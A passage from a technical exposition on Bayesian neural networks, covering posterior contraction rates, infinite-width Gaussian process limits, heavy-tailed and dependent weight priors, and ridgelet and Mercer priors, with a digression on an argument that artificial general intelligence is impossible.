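Nicholas Polson and Veronika Ročková proved in 2018 that deep ReLU networks with a spike-and-slab prior reach this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Such a prior sets each weight to exactly zero with some probability and otherwise draws it from a spread-out distribution, here uniform on a bounded interval.

The zeros came from the approximation theorem used in the proof, as Kong and Kim (2024) explain in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*. To reach an error of order M^(−2β), the theorem used layers with about M^(2d) units but only about M^(2d) log M non-zero weights in the whole network. For d = 1 and M = 10, that is 100 units per layer and a few hundred non-zero weights, while a single full layer has 10,000 weights. A fully connected network of that size is too complex to achieve the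 optimal rate. A later theorem needed only M^d units per layer and did not require any weights to be zero, but its weights could be as large as M², which Gaussian priors make extremely improbable.

Kong and Kim found fully connected networks with M^d units per layer and a depth of order log M whose weights all stay within a fixed bound. Their theorem covers ReLU and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The prior density must be at least c^T on every box [−κ, κ]^T, where T is the number of weights and the positive constant c may depend on κ but not on T. Independent Gaussian and Laplace priors meet this condition. The uniform distribution on [−1, 1] does not, because its density is zero outside that interval.

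Under this condition, the posterior concentrates around the true function at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to a power of log n. The width must be of order n^(d/(4β+2d)) and the depth of order log n, so the modeller must know β in advance to use this version of the theorem. The model also clips the network's output at a known bound on the true function. With constants again set to 1, ten inputs, β = 1 and a million observations give a width of about 316 and an error of about 0.3.

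The rate is much faster for targets built from simple parts. Suppose a function of ten inputs combines them two at a time, then combines the results two at a time, and so on. Kong and Kim prove that only the hardest part determines the rate. If each part has two inputs and β = 1, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4), so an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 observations instead of 10^12. The modeller chooses the width to suit the parts but does not have to know which inputs go together.

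The prior in these theorems changes with the number of observations, as it does in a 2025 theorem by Castillo and Egels for deep networks with heavy-tailed weights. Nguyen and colleagues removed this dependence for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and β ≤ 1. In their prior, the probability of width k can fall like 2^(−k), but probabilities proportional to e^(−k²) are too small at the widths needed for the data.

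The weights can follow several distributions, provided large output weights remain plausible. A heavy-tailed Student t distribution works without adjustment. For Gaussian output weights, Nguyen and colleagues use a variance of k^(3/d), which grows with the width, whereas the variance in Neal's limit shrinks. A variance fixed at 1 does not meet Nguyen and colleagues' condition, but that condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.

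| Theorem | Network | Weight prior | What depends on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polson and Ročková, 2018 | Deep, sparse | Zero, or uniform on a bounded interval | Parts of the architecture |
| Kong and Kim | Deep, fully connected | Gaussian, Laplace and many others | Width and depth |
| Castillo and Egels, 2025 | Deep | Heavy-tailed, such as Cauchy | Architecture and scale of the weights |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One hidden layer | Uniform, Gaussian or Student t, with random width | Nothing |

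Nguyen and colleagues use a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule, so they don't have to control the rest of the space. For every wrong function, the average of the likelihood ratio to the power η is below 1 and shrinks exponentially with n, so they need only show that the prior puts enough mass near f. They also clip the posterior draws at a level estimated from the data, because a few huge values could dominate the squared error. The squared error of the clipped posterior mean is then of order (log n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)). Whether the rate holds without clipping is an open question.

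Other papers extend the theory to new problems. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) concerns sparse networks and Besov spaces, which include functions that are smooth in some places and rough in others. *Operator-Split Bayesian Learning for Elliptic PDEs with Unequal Interior and Boundary Data* (2026) uses Kong and Kim's theorem to analyze networks that solve differential equations.

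### What training adds

All these rates are for the exact posterior, ordinary or fractional, which nobody can compute for a large network. Samplers approximate it, but spike-and-slab priors make sampling harder because the sampler has to search through patterns of zero weights. Most practitioners use gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error on the data. The theorems don't show that sampling or gradient descent finds weights that approximate the function well. Chong makes the same point about freezing random hidden layers. Proving that the resulting network can represent a function doesn't show that it can learn it.

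Some researchers have asked whether gradient descent behaves like a sampler anyway. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes experiments that trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights, typically until each one classified its whole training set correctly, and counted how often each pattern of answers on the test inputs came up. According to Scherlis and Belrose, this work gave evidence that gradient descent approximates Bayesian sampling, with the distribution of functions computed by randomly initialized networks as the prior.

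Scherlis and Belrose doubt that this is literally true of real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics would in principle sample from the posterior, but only if run for an unrealistically long time. They find it more plausible that training ends up in different low-error regions roughly in proportion to their prior probability. Their measurements are consistent with this, since networks that fitted the training data but generalized badly occupied smaller regions. Even if they are right, their hypothesis describes where training ends up when it succeeds and doesn't show that it will succeed.

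The exception is a network with random hidden weights. Training it is a least-squares problem with a known solution, so showing that a good approximation exists comes close to showing that training can find it. The data still have to determine the output weights, and the hidden layer may have to be very wide.

### From missing guarantees to an impossibility claim

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Opponents who cite universal approximation reason that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, so a large enough network can represent it. In reply, Landgrebe and Smith point to the gap between the existence of such a network and finding it by training.

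Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them from finite data. They add that it covers fixed functions on bounded regions, while living things face open and shifting situations. The theorem also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, and they deny that one exists for human intelligence.

Their first point is correct, so the simple argument from universal approximation to machine intelligence fails. But the lack of a guarantee that training will succeed is not evidence that it will fail. The same guarantee is missing for every task that networks have already learned by gradient descent.

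The case for impossibility therefore depends on another premise, that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic process, the average over one long history can differ from the average over many possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith argue that data from such a process never represent later situations, so a small training error does not guarantee good performance in them.

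Landgrebe and Smith's own example shows that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent learning. In each round, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, while almost every individual gambler loses about 5% a round in the long run. Wealth is non-ergodic here, yet a learner who records the multipliers soon has an accurate model of the process, including the individual decline. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple and say it does not generalize to real complex systems. But then the impossibility comes from some other feature of those systems, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no learner can cope with it. They also hold that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic situations without preparation, so they accept that some physical systems can do this.

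Language models satisfy the requirement of a bounded region. They read texts of limited length made of symbols from a finite list, so their set of possible inputs is finite. If the right answer depends on earlier events, the input can include them. In practice, a model may still receive inputs that differ from those it trained on, and the approximation theorems do not cover how well a trained network handles them.

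How well it copes has to be measured. Landgrebe and Smith question the measurements, and some of their criticism is sound. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks taken from public projects. An audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that a strong model had not consistently solved, and several companies' models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. These problems push scores in opposite directions, however, because memorized solutions raise a score, while some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers it.

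Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis, and that models still show measurable ability on tests designed to resist contamination. But they predict that when test material is continually renewed, machines will fail on sequences absent from their training data. One of their own figures is already evidence against this. SWE-bench Pro includes tasks from private commercial code, to keep them out of training data, and the leading models scored roughly 23% when it came out in 2025. Comparable models scored 70% or more on SWE-bench Verified, partly because its tasks were shorter and easier. But a system that could not handle unfamiliar code would have scored close to zero on SWE-bench Pro.

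## What random function does a network with independent weights produce?

For a wide network with independent weights, a typical draw from the prior looks like a draw from a Gaussian process. A modeller can't tell this from the probabilities in the previous section, such as 10^−63, because they are for small regions of weights. Neal (1994) showed the result for one hidden layer, and others have since extended it to deep networks. The Gaussian process has full support for almost every activation function, but the activation function and the weight variances fix its covariance before any data arrive.

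### A sum of many small terms

Take the network with one hidden layer and add a constant b₀ to its output:

f(x) = b₀ + Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to m.

Suppose all the parameters are independent with mean 0. Let b₀ be Gaussian with variance c, and let each output weight a_j have variance v/m, so that the output's variance does not grow with the width m. At a fixed input x, the m terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian as m grows, provided each term has finite variance. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that this condition holds for bounded σ, such as tanh, and for the other common activation functions if the hidden weights and thresholds are Gaussian.

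The same theorem applies to the list of values (f(x₁), …, f(x_k)) at any finite set of inputs, so these values become jointly Gaussian. The limit is therefore a Gaussian process. Its mean is 0 and its covariance function is

k(x, x′) = c + v·E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b)],

where E averages over the hidden weights and threshold of a single unit. Products of two different units drop out because their output weights are independent with mean 0.

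This covariance is exact at every width. The two-unit ReLU network from the first section has v = 2 and c = 0, and a thousand-unit network with the same v, c and hidden weight prior matches its variance at every input. Only the shape of the distribution changes with width. The probability of an output of exactly 0 falls from a quarter for two units to about one in a thousand for ten. The excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for distributions with heavier tails, is 15/m for Gaussian output weights, or 7.5 for two units and 0.15 for a hundred.

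The output weights affect the limit only through their variance. Setting each one to +√(v/m) or −√(v/m) with equal probability gives the same Gaussian process as using Gaussian weights of the same variance. The limit depends on the whole distribution of the hidden weights, because that distribution enters the average E.

Neal found that smooth units such as tanh produce smooth draws, while hard steps produce draws as jagged as Brownian motion, the path of a particle that molecules hit at random. For nearby inputs x and x′, the correlation between f(x) and f(x′) falls below 1 in proportion to the squared distance between them with smooth units, and in proportion to the distance itself with hard steps.

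### The covariance of ReLU networks

The average E has a closed form for several activation functions. The simplest ReLU case has no thresholds, c = 0, v = 2 and standard Gaussian hidden weights. Let x and x′ be perpendicular inputs of length 1. Then w·x and w·x′ are independent standard Gaussians. After ReLU, each has mean 1/√(2π) and mean square 1/2. The mean of their product is 1/(2π), so the correlation between f(x) and f(x′) is

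(1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

The outputs at two inputs separated by an angle θ have correlation (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. This depends only on the angle, not on the lengths of the inputs, and falls from 1 at θ = 0 to 0 for opposite directions. Because max(0, w·tx) = t·max(0, w·x) for every t > 0, every function drawn is linear along each ray from the origin, so the outputs at two inputs on the same ray have correlation 1 however far apart the inputs are.

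A threshold acts like the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. With one real input and standard Gaussian thresholds, the formula therefore applies to the vectors (x, 1). The vectors for x = 0 and x = 1 are 45 degrees apart, which gives the correlation of 0.76 from the first section. The vectors for x = 1 and x = 100 are also about 45 degrees apart, so f(1) and f(100) have a correlation of 0.76 too.

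In *Computing with Infinite Networks* (1996), Williams derived the covariance for sigmoidal units that use the error function, a curve very similar to tanh. Far from the origin, the average E approaches 1 − 2θ/π, so it again depends only on the angle θ between the inputs. Perpendicular inputs give 0 and opposite inputs give −1, since most sigmoids are close to +1 on one side and to −1 on the other. Given k, one can do Bayesian regression with infinitely many units by solving a linear system with one equation per data point. Williams pointed out that, paradoxically, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one.

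### Deeper networks

Lee and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues extended Neal's result to several hidden layers in 2018. Give each weight a variance of v divided by the number of units (or inputs) that feed the layer, and give each threshold variance c. The weighted sums that enter the first hidden layer have covariance

k₁(x, x′) = c + v·(x·x′)/d,

where d is the number of inputs. Each further layer then transforms the covariance by the same rule:

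k_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = c + v·E[σ(z) σ(z′)].

Here z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variances k_ℓ(x, x) and k_ℓ(x′, x′), and covariance k_ℓ(x, x′). The last step gives the covariance of the output.

This is because a layer with Gaussian weights is exactly Gaussian once the layers before it are fixed. Its covariance is an average over the units of the previous layer, and when there are many units, this average hardly varies from one draw of the weights to the next.

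For ReLU without thresholds, the recursion raises the correlation between the outputs at two perpendicular inputs from 0.32 with one hidden layer to 0.49 with two, 0.60 with three and 0.87 with ten. The correlation tends to 1 as the depth grows, so a draw from a very deep network of this kind is nearly a random number times the length of x, and barely depends on the direction of x.

The same recursion shows how large the output variance becomes if the modeller does not divide the weight variances by the width. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) reports that people commonly give every parameter an independent standard Gaussian prior, whatever the size of the network. With four hidden layers of 50 units, the output at the origin then has a standard deviation of around 10³. At x = 0, the sums in the first layer are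 just the thresholds, which have variance 1. At each later layer, ReLU halves the mean square, summing over 50 units multiplies it by 50, and the threshold adds 1. The variances are therefore 1, 26, 651, 16,276 and 406,901, which gives the output a standard deviation of about 640. If each weight has variance 1/50 instead, the output's standard deviation is 1.4.

A prior with a standard deviation of 640 is orders of magnitude too wide for data rescaled to lie around 0 and 1. Adding units widens the prior further, since its standard deviation grows with the square root of the width at every layer.

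### How wide is wide enough?

Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, study networks of fixed depth with Gaussian weights, whose hidden layers all have a width of order n. For the outputs at a finite set of inputs, the total variation distance from the Gaussian limit is at most a constant divided by n. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The constant depends on the inputs, the depth and the activation function. The rate cannot be improved in general, because a matching lower bound holds for a single input.

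Williams had expected the slower rate n^(−1/2), which is usual for the central limit theorem. Gaussian output weights give faster convergence because, for fixed hidden weights, the output at x is exactly Gaussian and only its variance is random. For one hidden layer of m ReLU units and c = 0, this variance has a relative standard deviation of √(5/m), or 10% for 500 units. The output is thus a mixture of Gaussians, some slightly too wide and others slightly too narrow. These errors cancel to first order, and the remaining error is proportional to the square of the variance's fluctuation, which is of order 1/m.

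The bound requires the limiting covariance matrix at the chosen inputs to be invertible. For continuous, non-polynomial σ and thresholds with positive variance, it's enough for the inputs to be different from each other. Without thresholds, no two inputs may lie on the same line through the origin.

Two random functions can have close joint distributions at a few inputs and still differ widely somewhere in a region, and the known guarantees for whole functions are weaker. For deep networks with very smooth activation functions, Celli and Peccati cite a bound of order n^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times the width. For one hidden layer, *A quantitative functional central limit theorem for shallow neural networks* (2023) gives rates that range from 1/√n for very smooth activation functions down to a logarithmic rate for ReLU. These are all upper bounds, so the true distance may be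 smaller.

Celli and Peccati also show that, for a fixed data set and a bounded, continuous likelihood, the network's posterior at finitely many inputs approaches that of the Gaussian process, again at the rate 1/n. But the constant in this bound contains the ratio of the largest possible likelihood to its average under the prior, multiplied by a second factor of the same size. If the average is a thousandth of the maximum, the two factors together contribute about a million. More data usually lower the average, so the bound does not help when the data set grows along with the network. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks whose width and number of training examples grow in proportion, and linked them to Student's t-processes instead of Gaussian ones.

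In small experiments, finite networks can closely match the infinite-width limit at modest widths. Williams compared the predictions of sigmoidal networks with those of the limit on data with one input, and found that the networks usually needed hundreds of units to match, though sometimes ten were enough. Foong and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and two clusters of data points in the plane. They approximated its posterior by long simulation, and the result was almost indistinguishable from the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process.

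### When the limit has full support

We can determine exactly whether the limit has full support, because a standard result shows that the support of a Gaussian process with mean 0 and continuous draws is the closure of its kernel space. The kernel space, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, contains the functions k(·, x′) for every x′, their weighted sums, and the limits of those sums in a norm that k defines. For the random horizontal line, k is constant, so the kernel space and the support both consist of the constant functions.

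For the limit of a one-hidden-layer network, the kernel space consists of the averages E[g(w, b) σ(w·x + b)], where g has a finite mean square, plus constants if c > 0. These averages are infinitely wide networks in which g serves as the output weights. Li and Yang's proof for random hidden weights used averages of the same form.

Suppose the closure of the kernel space on a closed bounded region D is not the whole space of continuous functions. Then, as in Cybenko's proof, there is a nonzero signed measure μ that integrates every function in the kernel space to zero. In particular it integrates every k(·, x′) to zero, and integrating once more over x′ gives

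0 = ∫∫ k(x, x′) dμ(x) dμ(x′) = c·μ(D)² + v·E[(∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x))²].

Neither term on the right can be negative, so both are zero. A square with mean zero is zero with probability one. If the hidden weights and thresholds have a positive density everywhere, ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) must therefore be zero for almost all w and b. For continuous σ this integral is continuous in w and b, so it is zero for all of them. If σ is not a polynomial, the theorem of Leshno and colleagues implies that weighted sums of units are dense, so μ must be zero, which is a contradiction.

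If σ is a polynomial, every draw is a polynomial of at most the same degree, and so is every function in the support. Therefore, if σ is continuous and the weights and thresholds are spread over all values, the limit has full support exactly when σ is not a polynomial. *On the Approximation Properties of Random ReLU Features* (2018) uses the same signed-measure argument to prove that the kernel space is dense.

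The condition on the hidden weights is easy to violate. If w and b are each −1 or +1 with equal probability, a network with one input has only four different ReLU units. On [0, 1] two of them are zero and the other two are 1 + x and 1 − x, so every draw is a straight line, even at infinite width. Leaving out the thresholds also prevents full support, as it does for networks of random width.

*Beyond ReLU* (2025) describes the kernel spaces of deep networks for inputs on a sphere. With a polynomial activation function of degree r and h hidden layers, the space consists of polynomials of degree at most r^h. With a smooth activation function that is not a polynomial, the space contains all polynomials, which are dense. Networks that can produce only even or only odd functions are exceptions. For example, every draw from a tanh network without thresholds is odd.

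The result for the limit carries over to finite networks that are wide enough. The network converges to the Gaussian process as a whole random function, at least under Celli and Peccati's conditions on σ, which ReLU, tanh and the logistic function meet. So for each g and ε, every sufficiently wide network falls within ε of g with at least half the probability that the limit does. The box argument doesn't give this bound, because the probability of any one box of weights goes to zero as the width grows. The number of boxes that give similar functions grows fast enough to make up for this.

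### What the covariance fixes

A positive probability may still be absurdly small. Consider the ReLU limit with one input, v = 2 and standard Gaussian hidden weights and thresholds, and compare the target cos(4πx) on [0, 1] with the zero function. Each ReLU unit bends the graph at one point, and a very wide network has many tiny independent bends. The second derivative of a draw therefore behaves like white noise, here with variance 4/(π(1 + x²)²) per unit of length. The squared norm of g in the kernel space is then at least

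∫ g″(x)² · π(1 + x²)²/4 dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

This integral is about 18,400 for cos(4πx) but only about 23 for the parabola 2x(1 − x). For small ε, the ε-neighbourhood of g is e^(−‖g‖²/2) times as probable as that of the zero function, where ‖g‖ is the norm. For cos(4πx), this factor is below 10^−3,900.

The modeller can make such a target more probable by choosing a different σ or different variances. According to Neal, a larger variance for the input weights of tanh units makes the draws wigglier. For ReLU, multiplying all hidden weights and thresholds by a constant only rescales the function. Depth changes the roughness of draws for only some activation functions. *Beyond ReLU* finds that the kernel space of ReLU networks contains the same functions at every depth, whereas for activation functions with a jump, each added layer brings in rougher functions.

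*The Ridgelet Prior* raises the problem that the covariance of a network need not be local. A modeller usually wants k(x, x′) to fall towards zero as x′ moves away from x, so that predictions become uncertain far from the data. The ReLU network without thresholds lacks this property. Suppose we measure 0.5 at an input x of length 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. At 10x, nine units away, the standard deviation falls from 10 to 1.0, and the posterior mean is 4.95. At an input of length 10 perpendicular to x, the standard deviation falls only from 10 to 9.5. With the covariance exp(−|x − x′|²/2), the measurement would have practically no effect at either point.

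Data don't change the covariance function. In Gaussian process regression with fixed variances, the posterior standard deviation depends on where the measurements were made and not on the measured values, so a surprising result doesn't widen the error bars. If the network has several outputs, they become independent in the limit, and data about one output contain no information about the others. One remedy is to build the weight prior from a covariance the modeller chooses, and another is to drop the assumption that the weights are independent with finite variance.

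### Heavy tails and hidden features

In the Gaussian limit, each unit contributes a negligible amount to the output. With 10,000 units and v = 1, the output weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the largest is typically about 0.04. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2022) quotes Neal's early objection that such units do not represent "hidden features" of the data.

Neal's alternative was output weights with infinite variance. If the output weights follow a Cauchy distribution with scale 1/m, the expected number larger than t in absolute value is about 2/(πt), whatever the width. For t = 0.5 this is 1.3, so even a network with a million units usually has one or two that contribute substantially. The central limit theorem no longer applies, but the sum still has a limit, because a sum of m Cauchy variables with scale 1/m is again Cauchy with scale 1. More generally, weights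 whose tails fall off like t^(−α), with α between 0 and 2, need the scale m^(−1/α) and lead to an α-stable process. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reviews the papers, from 2020 onwards, that proved this for feedforward networks. *Wide Stable Neural Networks* (2024) studies the convergence of whole functions and uses the limit to reconstruct images and signals with sharp edges.

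Inference is harder here than with Gaussian processes. In 2022 Neal saw no feasible way to work directly with the limiting process, and added that "actual networks might be useful after all!" *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives a method for networks with one hidden layer. The limit is Gaussian once certain random variances are fixed, so one can simulate the variances and then use the ordinary Gaussian process formulas given those values.

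### Random variances and random covariances

Williams remarked that drawing the common variance of all output weights at random (from an inverse gamma distribution, in his example) makes the weights and hence the units dependent, so the limit is no longer Gaussian. Given the variance, the limit is a Gaussian process, so overall it is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different scales.

*Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* gives every hidden unit its own random variance, shared by all the weights leaving that unit. If the sum of the variances in each layer converges in distribution as the layer widens, the network converges to a mixture of Gaussian processes with a random covariance. In *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025), the covariance at each layer has up to two parts besides the contribution of the thresholds.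 These are the average E over infinitely many negligible units and a sum over individual units whose variance stays appreciable in the limit. Multiple outputs are now uncorrelated but dependent, because a unit with a large variance tends to affect all of them.

In a simple case, each of the m units in a single hidden layer is on with probability 3/m and off otherwise. As m grows, the number of active units approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 3. No unit is active in about 5% of draws, and ten or more are active in about 0.1%. The limit is a prior over finite networks of random width. Every width has positive probability, so by the argument from the previous section, the prior has full support if σ is continuous and not a polynomial and the weights of the active units have a positive density.

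The full-support argument also works when infinitely many individual units remain, as they do with Cauchy weights. Given the random variances and hidden weights, the draw is a Gaussian process. Any measure μ that vanishes on its kernel space must integrate each remaining unit to zero. The weights and thresholds of these units are dense among all possible values, so by continuity μ integrates every unit to zero. If the draws are continuous, the condition on σ is the same as before.

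Apollonio and colleagues derive the posterior for such networks with Gaussian noise. It is again a mixture of Gaussian processes, but the data shift the mixture's weights towards covariances that explain them well. With fixed variances, the covariance is a single known function, so there is nothing to reweight. The formula requires the random covariance matrix at the data points to be invertible with probability one. They prove this for linearly independent inputs, or for distinct inputs under somewhat stronger assumptions, provided the layers don't end up with finitely many active units. The example with a Poisson number of units fails this requirement.

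Their limits take the layer widths to infinity one after another. Apollonio and colleagues show that the order does not matter if σ is continuous and bounded, and also for some unbounded σ, including ReLU, if only finitely many individual units remain in the layers after the first. Celli and Peccati's bounds for Gaussian weights allow all the widths to grow together.

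## Can a weight prior be chosen so that the network imitates a given Gaussian process?

A modeller usually wants to choose the covariance function rather than accept the one implied by the activation function and the weight variances. Someone who expects a smooth curve with a yearly cycle can write down a covariance function for it, but needs a network whose random functions have that covariance. This is claim (c) from the first section, with a Gaussian process as the target. The modeller can adapt either the distribution of the weights or the activation function. The most general theorem adapts the weight distribution and keeps the activation function fixed.

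### From a function to its output weights

Takuo Matsubara, Chris Oates and François-Xavier Briol proved this theorem in *The Ridgelet Prior*. They start from a formula that turns a function into the weights of a network. Like the formula behind Funahashi's proof, it writes a function as a network with a continuum of hidden units, one for every weight vector w and threshold b:

f(x) = ∫∫ R(w, b) σ(w·x + b) dw db.

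R(w, b) is the output weight of the unit with weights w and threshold b. The ridgelet transform computes it from the function:

R(w, b) = ∫ ψ(w·x + b) f(x) dx.

The function ψ depends on σ and on the number of inputs, and it must be scaled so that the first formula undoes the second. For ReLU and one input, ψ can be a multiple of the fourth derivative of the bell curve e^(−t²/2), a short wiggle whose product with any cubic polynomial integrates to zero. R(w, b) is therefore close to zero if f is nearly cubic within a distance of about 1/|w| from x = −b/w, and large if f oscillates on that scale there.

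Replacing the integrals with sums gives a finite network. The sum over x runs over a grid of D points that covers the input region. The sum over w and b runs over N hidden units, whose weights and thresholds are random draws from Gaussians with standard deviations σ_w and σ_b. (The subscripts distinguish these numbers from the activation function σ.) The output weight of unit i is then

a_i = Σ Ψ_ij f(x_j), with j running from 1 to D,

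where Ψ_ij is ψ(w_i·x_j + b_i) multiplied by the step sizes of the two sums. In matrix form, a = Ψf. This recipe gives an approximating network for any smooth function f, without any training.

Now let f be a draw from the target Gaussian process. Its values at the grid points are jointly Gaussian, with a list of means m and a covariance matrix K whose entries are k(x_i, x_j). The output weights are weighted sums of these values, so they are jointly Gaussian too:

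a ~ N(Ψm, ΨKΨᵀ).

This is the ridgelet prior. The modeller draws the hidden weights, computes Ψ from them, and then draws the output weights from this distribution.

The output weights are no longer independent. Suppose one unit's output weight is f(0) − f(1) and another's is f(1), where f(0) and f(1) each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Both output weights then have variance 1, but their correlation is −0.5. Their distribution also depends on the hidden weights, because Ψ does. Matsubara and colleagues think this dependence is essential for imitating a covariance of the user's choice. The output weights can also depend strongly on one another. With 3,000 units and a grid of 200 points, 200 random numbers determine all 3,000 output weights, given the hidden weights.

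### The error bound

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and makes these assumptions:

- The inputs lie in a bounded region.
- The target's mean function is continuously differentiable, and its covariance function k(x, x′) has continuous derivatives with respect to x, x′ and both together.
- The activation function is bounded, its slope is bounded, and a suitable ψ exists for it.

The covariance exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²)) meets the second condition, but the Brownian motion covariance min(s, t) does not, because it is not differentiable where s = t.

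The recipe builds a network f̃ from each draw f of the Gaussian process. The theorem bounds the root-mean-square difference between f(x) and f̃(x) over draws of f. With probability at least 1 − δ over the hidden weights, this difference is at most a constant times the sum of four terms, at every input x in the region. The constant is the product of a factor that measures the size of the mean, the covariance and their derivatives, and a factor C that does not depend on the target, σ_w, σ_b, D, N or δ.

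The table gives the four terms and the settings that reduce each to 0.1 for one input and δ = 0.05. With the constant set to 1, the bound on the gap is then 0.4.

| Term | Source of the error | Setting that makes it 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/σ_w | The hidden weights are limited in size | σ_w = 10 |
| σ_w^d (σ_w + 1)/σ_b | The thresholds are limited in spread | σ_b = 1,100 |
| σ_b σ_w^d (σ_w + 1)/D^(1/d) | A grid replaces the integral over x | D ≈ 1.2 × 10^6 |
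| σ_b σ_w^d (σ_w + √log(1/δ))/√N | Random units replace the integral over w and b | N ≈ 1.7 × 10^12 |

Larger hidden weights reduce the first error term but increase the other three, and more widely spread thresholds reduce the second but increase the last two. Halving all four terms therefore takes about 4,000 times as many units. With ten inputs, an error of 0.1 per term requires about 10^48 units and more than 10^240 grid points.

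Unlike the theorems of Cybenko and of Leshno and colleagues, the ridgelet theorem gives an explicit distribution for the weights and, up to a constant, a sufficient number of units.

Given the hidden weights, the network's output is exactly Gaussian at any width, so the theorem does not need a central limit theorem. If the target has mean 0 and the bound is e, the gap between the network and the target at a given input is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most e, so it exceeds 2e in at most about 5% of draws. The bound applies to each input separately, so it also controls the joint distribution at any finite set of inputs and the mean squared gap over the whole region.

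It does not control the uniform error of a single draw, since f and f̃ may differ by much more than e at some input that varies from draw to draw. The proof of a separate theorem in the paper's appendix bounds the root mean square of the largest gap over the whole region. That theorem is mainly meant to cover unbounded activation functions such as ReLU. It requires smoother draws from the target process and gives a weaker rate. With one input, all constants set to 1 and δ = 0.05, bringing each of its four terms down to 0.1 takes about 6 × 10^16 units.

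### The bound compared with experiments

In practice, far fewer units are enough. Matsubara and colleagues imitated a Gaussian process with the covariance exp(−|x − x′|²/(2 × 1.5²)) for one input between −5 and 5. They used tanh units, σ_w = 3, σ_b = 12 and 200 grid points. With 3,000 units, the network's random functions were almost indistinguishable from draws of the target.

For these settings, the four terms of the bound add up to about 5. The target has a standard deviation of 1, so a network that always outputs zero has an error of only 1, and the bound is uninformative. The experiment shows how loose this upper bound can be.

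Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this experiment. With one input, the ψ that the paper lists for tanh is a multiple of the second derivative of e^(−t²/2) sin(πt/2). The theorem requires a certain integral over frequencies to be finite, and for this ψ it diverges, though only logarithmically. Differentiating ψ twice more and rescaling it removes the problem, so the theorem applies to tanh with the new ψ.

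The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as the last term predicts. The best values of σ_w and σ_b depended on the width. With σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 2, the network's covariance was too flat, and adding units did not help. With σ_w = 5 and σ_b = 30, the covariance had the right shape but was too large at small widths. Increasing both values along with the width worked better than either extreme. Bell-shaped units converged faster than ReLU units, and a periodic covariance was the hardest of the three targets to imitate.

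The construction extends to several hidden layers, with a separate discretization at each one. With 10,000 units per layer, the network with one hidden layer matched the target more closely than those with two to five. The theorem does not cover these deeper networks.

A prior that resembles the target Gaussian process might still lead to different predictions, so Matsubara and colleagues also compared posteriors. They used 43 consecutive months of carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii to predict the concentration up to 23 months ahead. The target Gaussian process had a rising straight line as its mean and a periodic covariance for the seasons. A network with 500 tanh units and the ridgelet prior gave predictions and error bands closer to those of the Gaussian process than the same network with an independent prior on its weights.

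This comparison is by eye, and the rival prior may have been a weak baseline. It gave each output weight a scale of 0.1/√500. If that is a standard deviation, the network's output has a prior standard deviation of at most 0.1, although the measurements were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

Linear regression handles the output weights, so a posterior sampler only has to explore the hidden weights. The number of operations in each evaluation of the prior density still grows with the cube of the width.

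### Mercer priors

Alberts and Bilionis avoid this cost by writing down a density for all the weights at once:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−‖f_θ‖²/2).

Here θ is the set of all the weights, f_θ is the network's function, and ‖·‖ is the norm of the target's kernel space. The previous section used the same exponential to compare the probabilities of small neighbourhoods of two functions. For Brownian motion on [0, 1], the squared norm of f is the integral of f′(t)², which is 1 for the line t and about 79 for the wave sin(4πt). The density is therefore 0.61 at weights that produce the line and 7 × 10^−18 at weights that produce the wave.

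The name comes from Mercer's theorem, which writes a covariance function as a sum over eigenfunctions φ_n with eigenvalues λ_n:

k(s, t) = Σ λ_n φ_n(s) φ_n(t).

The squared norm is then Σ c_n²/λ_n, where c_n is the integral of f_θ(t)φ_n(t). A sampler can estimate this sum without bias from a few random eigenfunctions and a few random inputs, and the computation per estimate grows linearly with the number of weights. Because each c_n is squared, the sampler has to estimate it twice from separate random inputs and multiply the results. Squaring a single noisy estimate would give too large a value on average.

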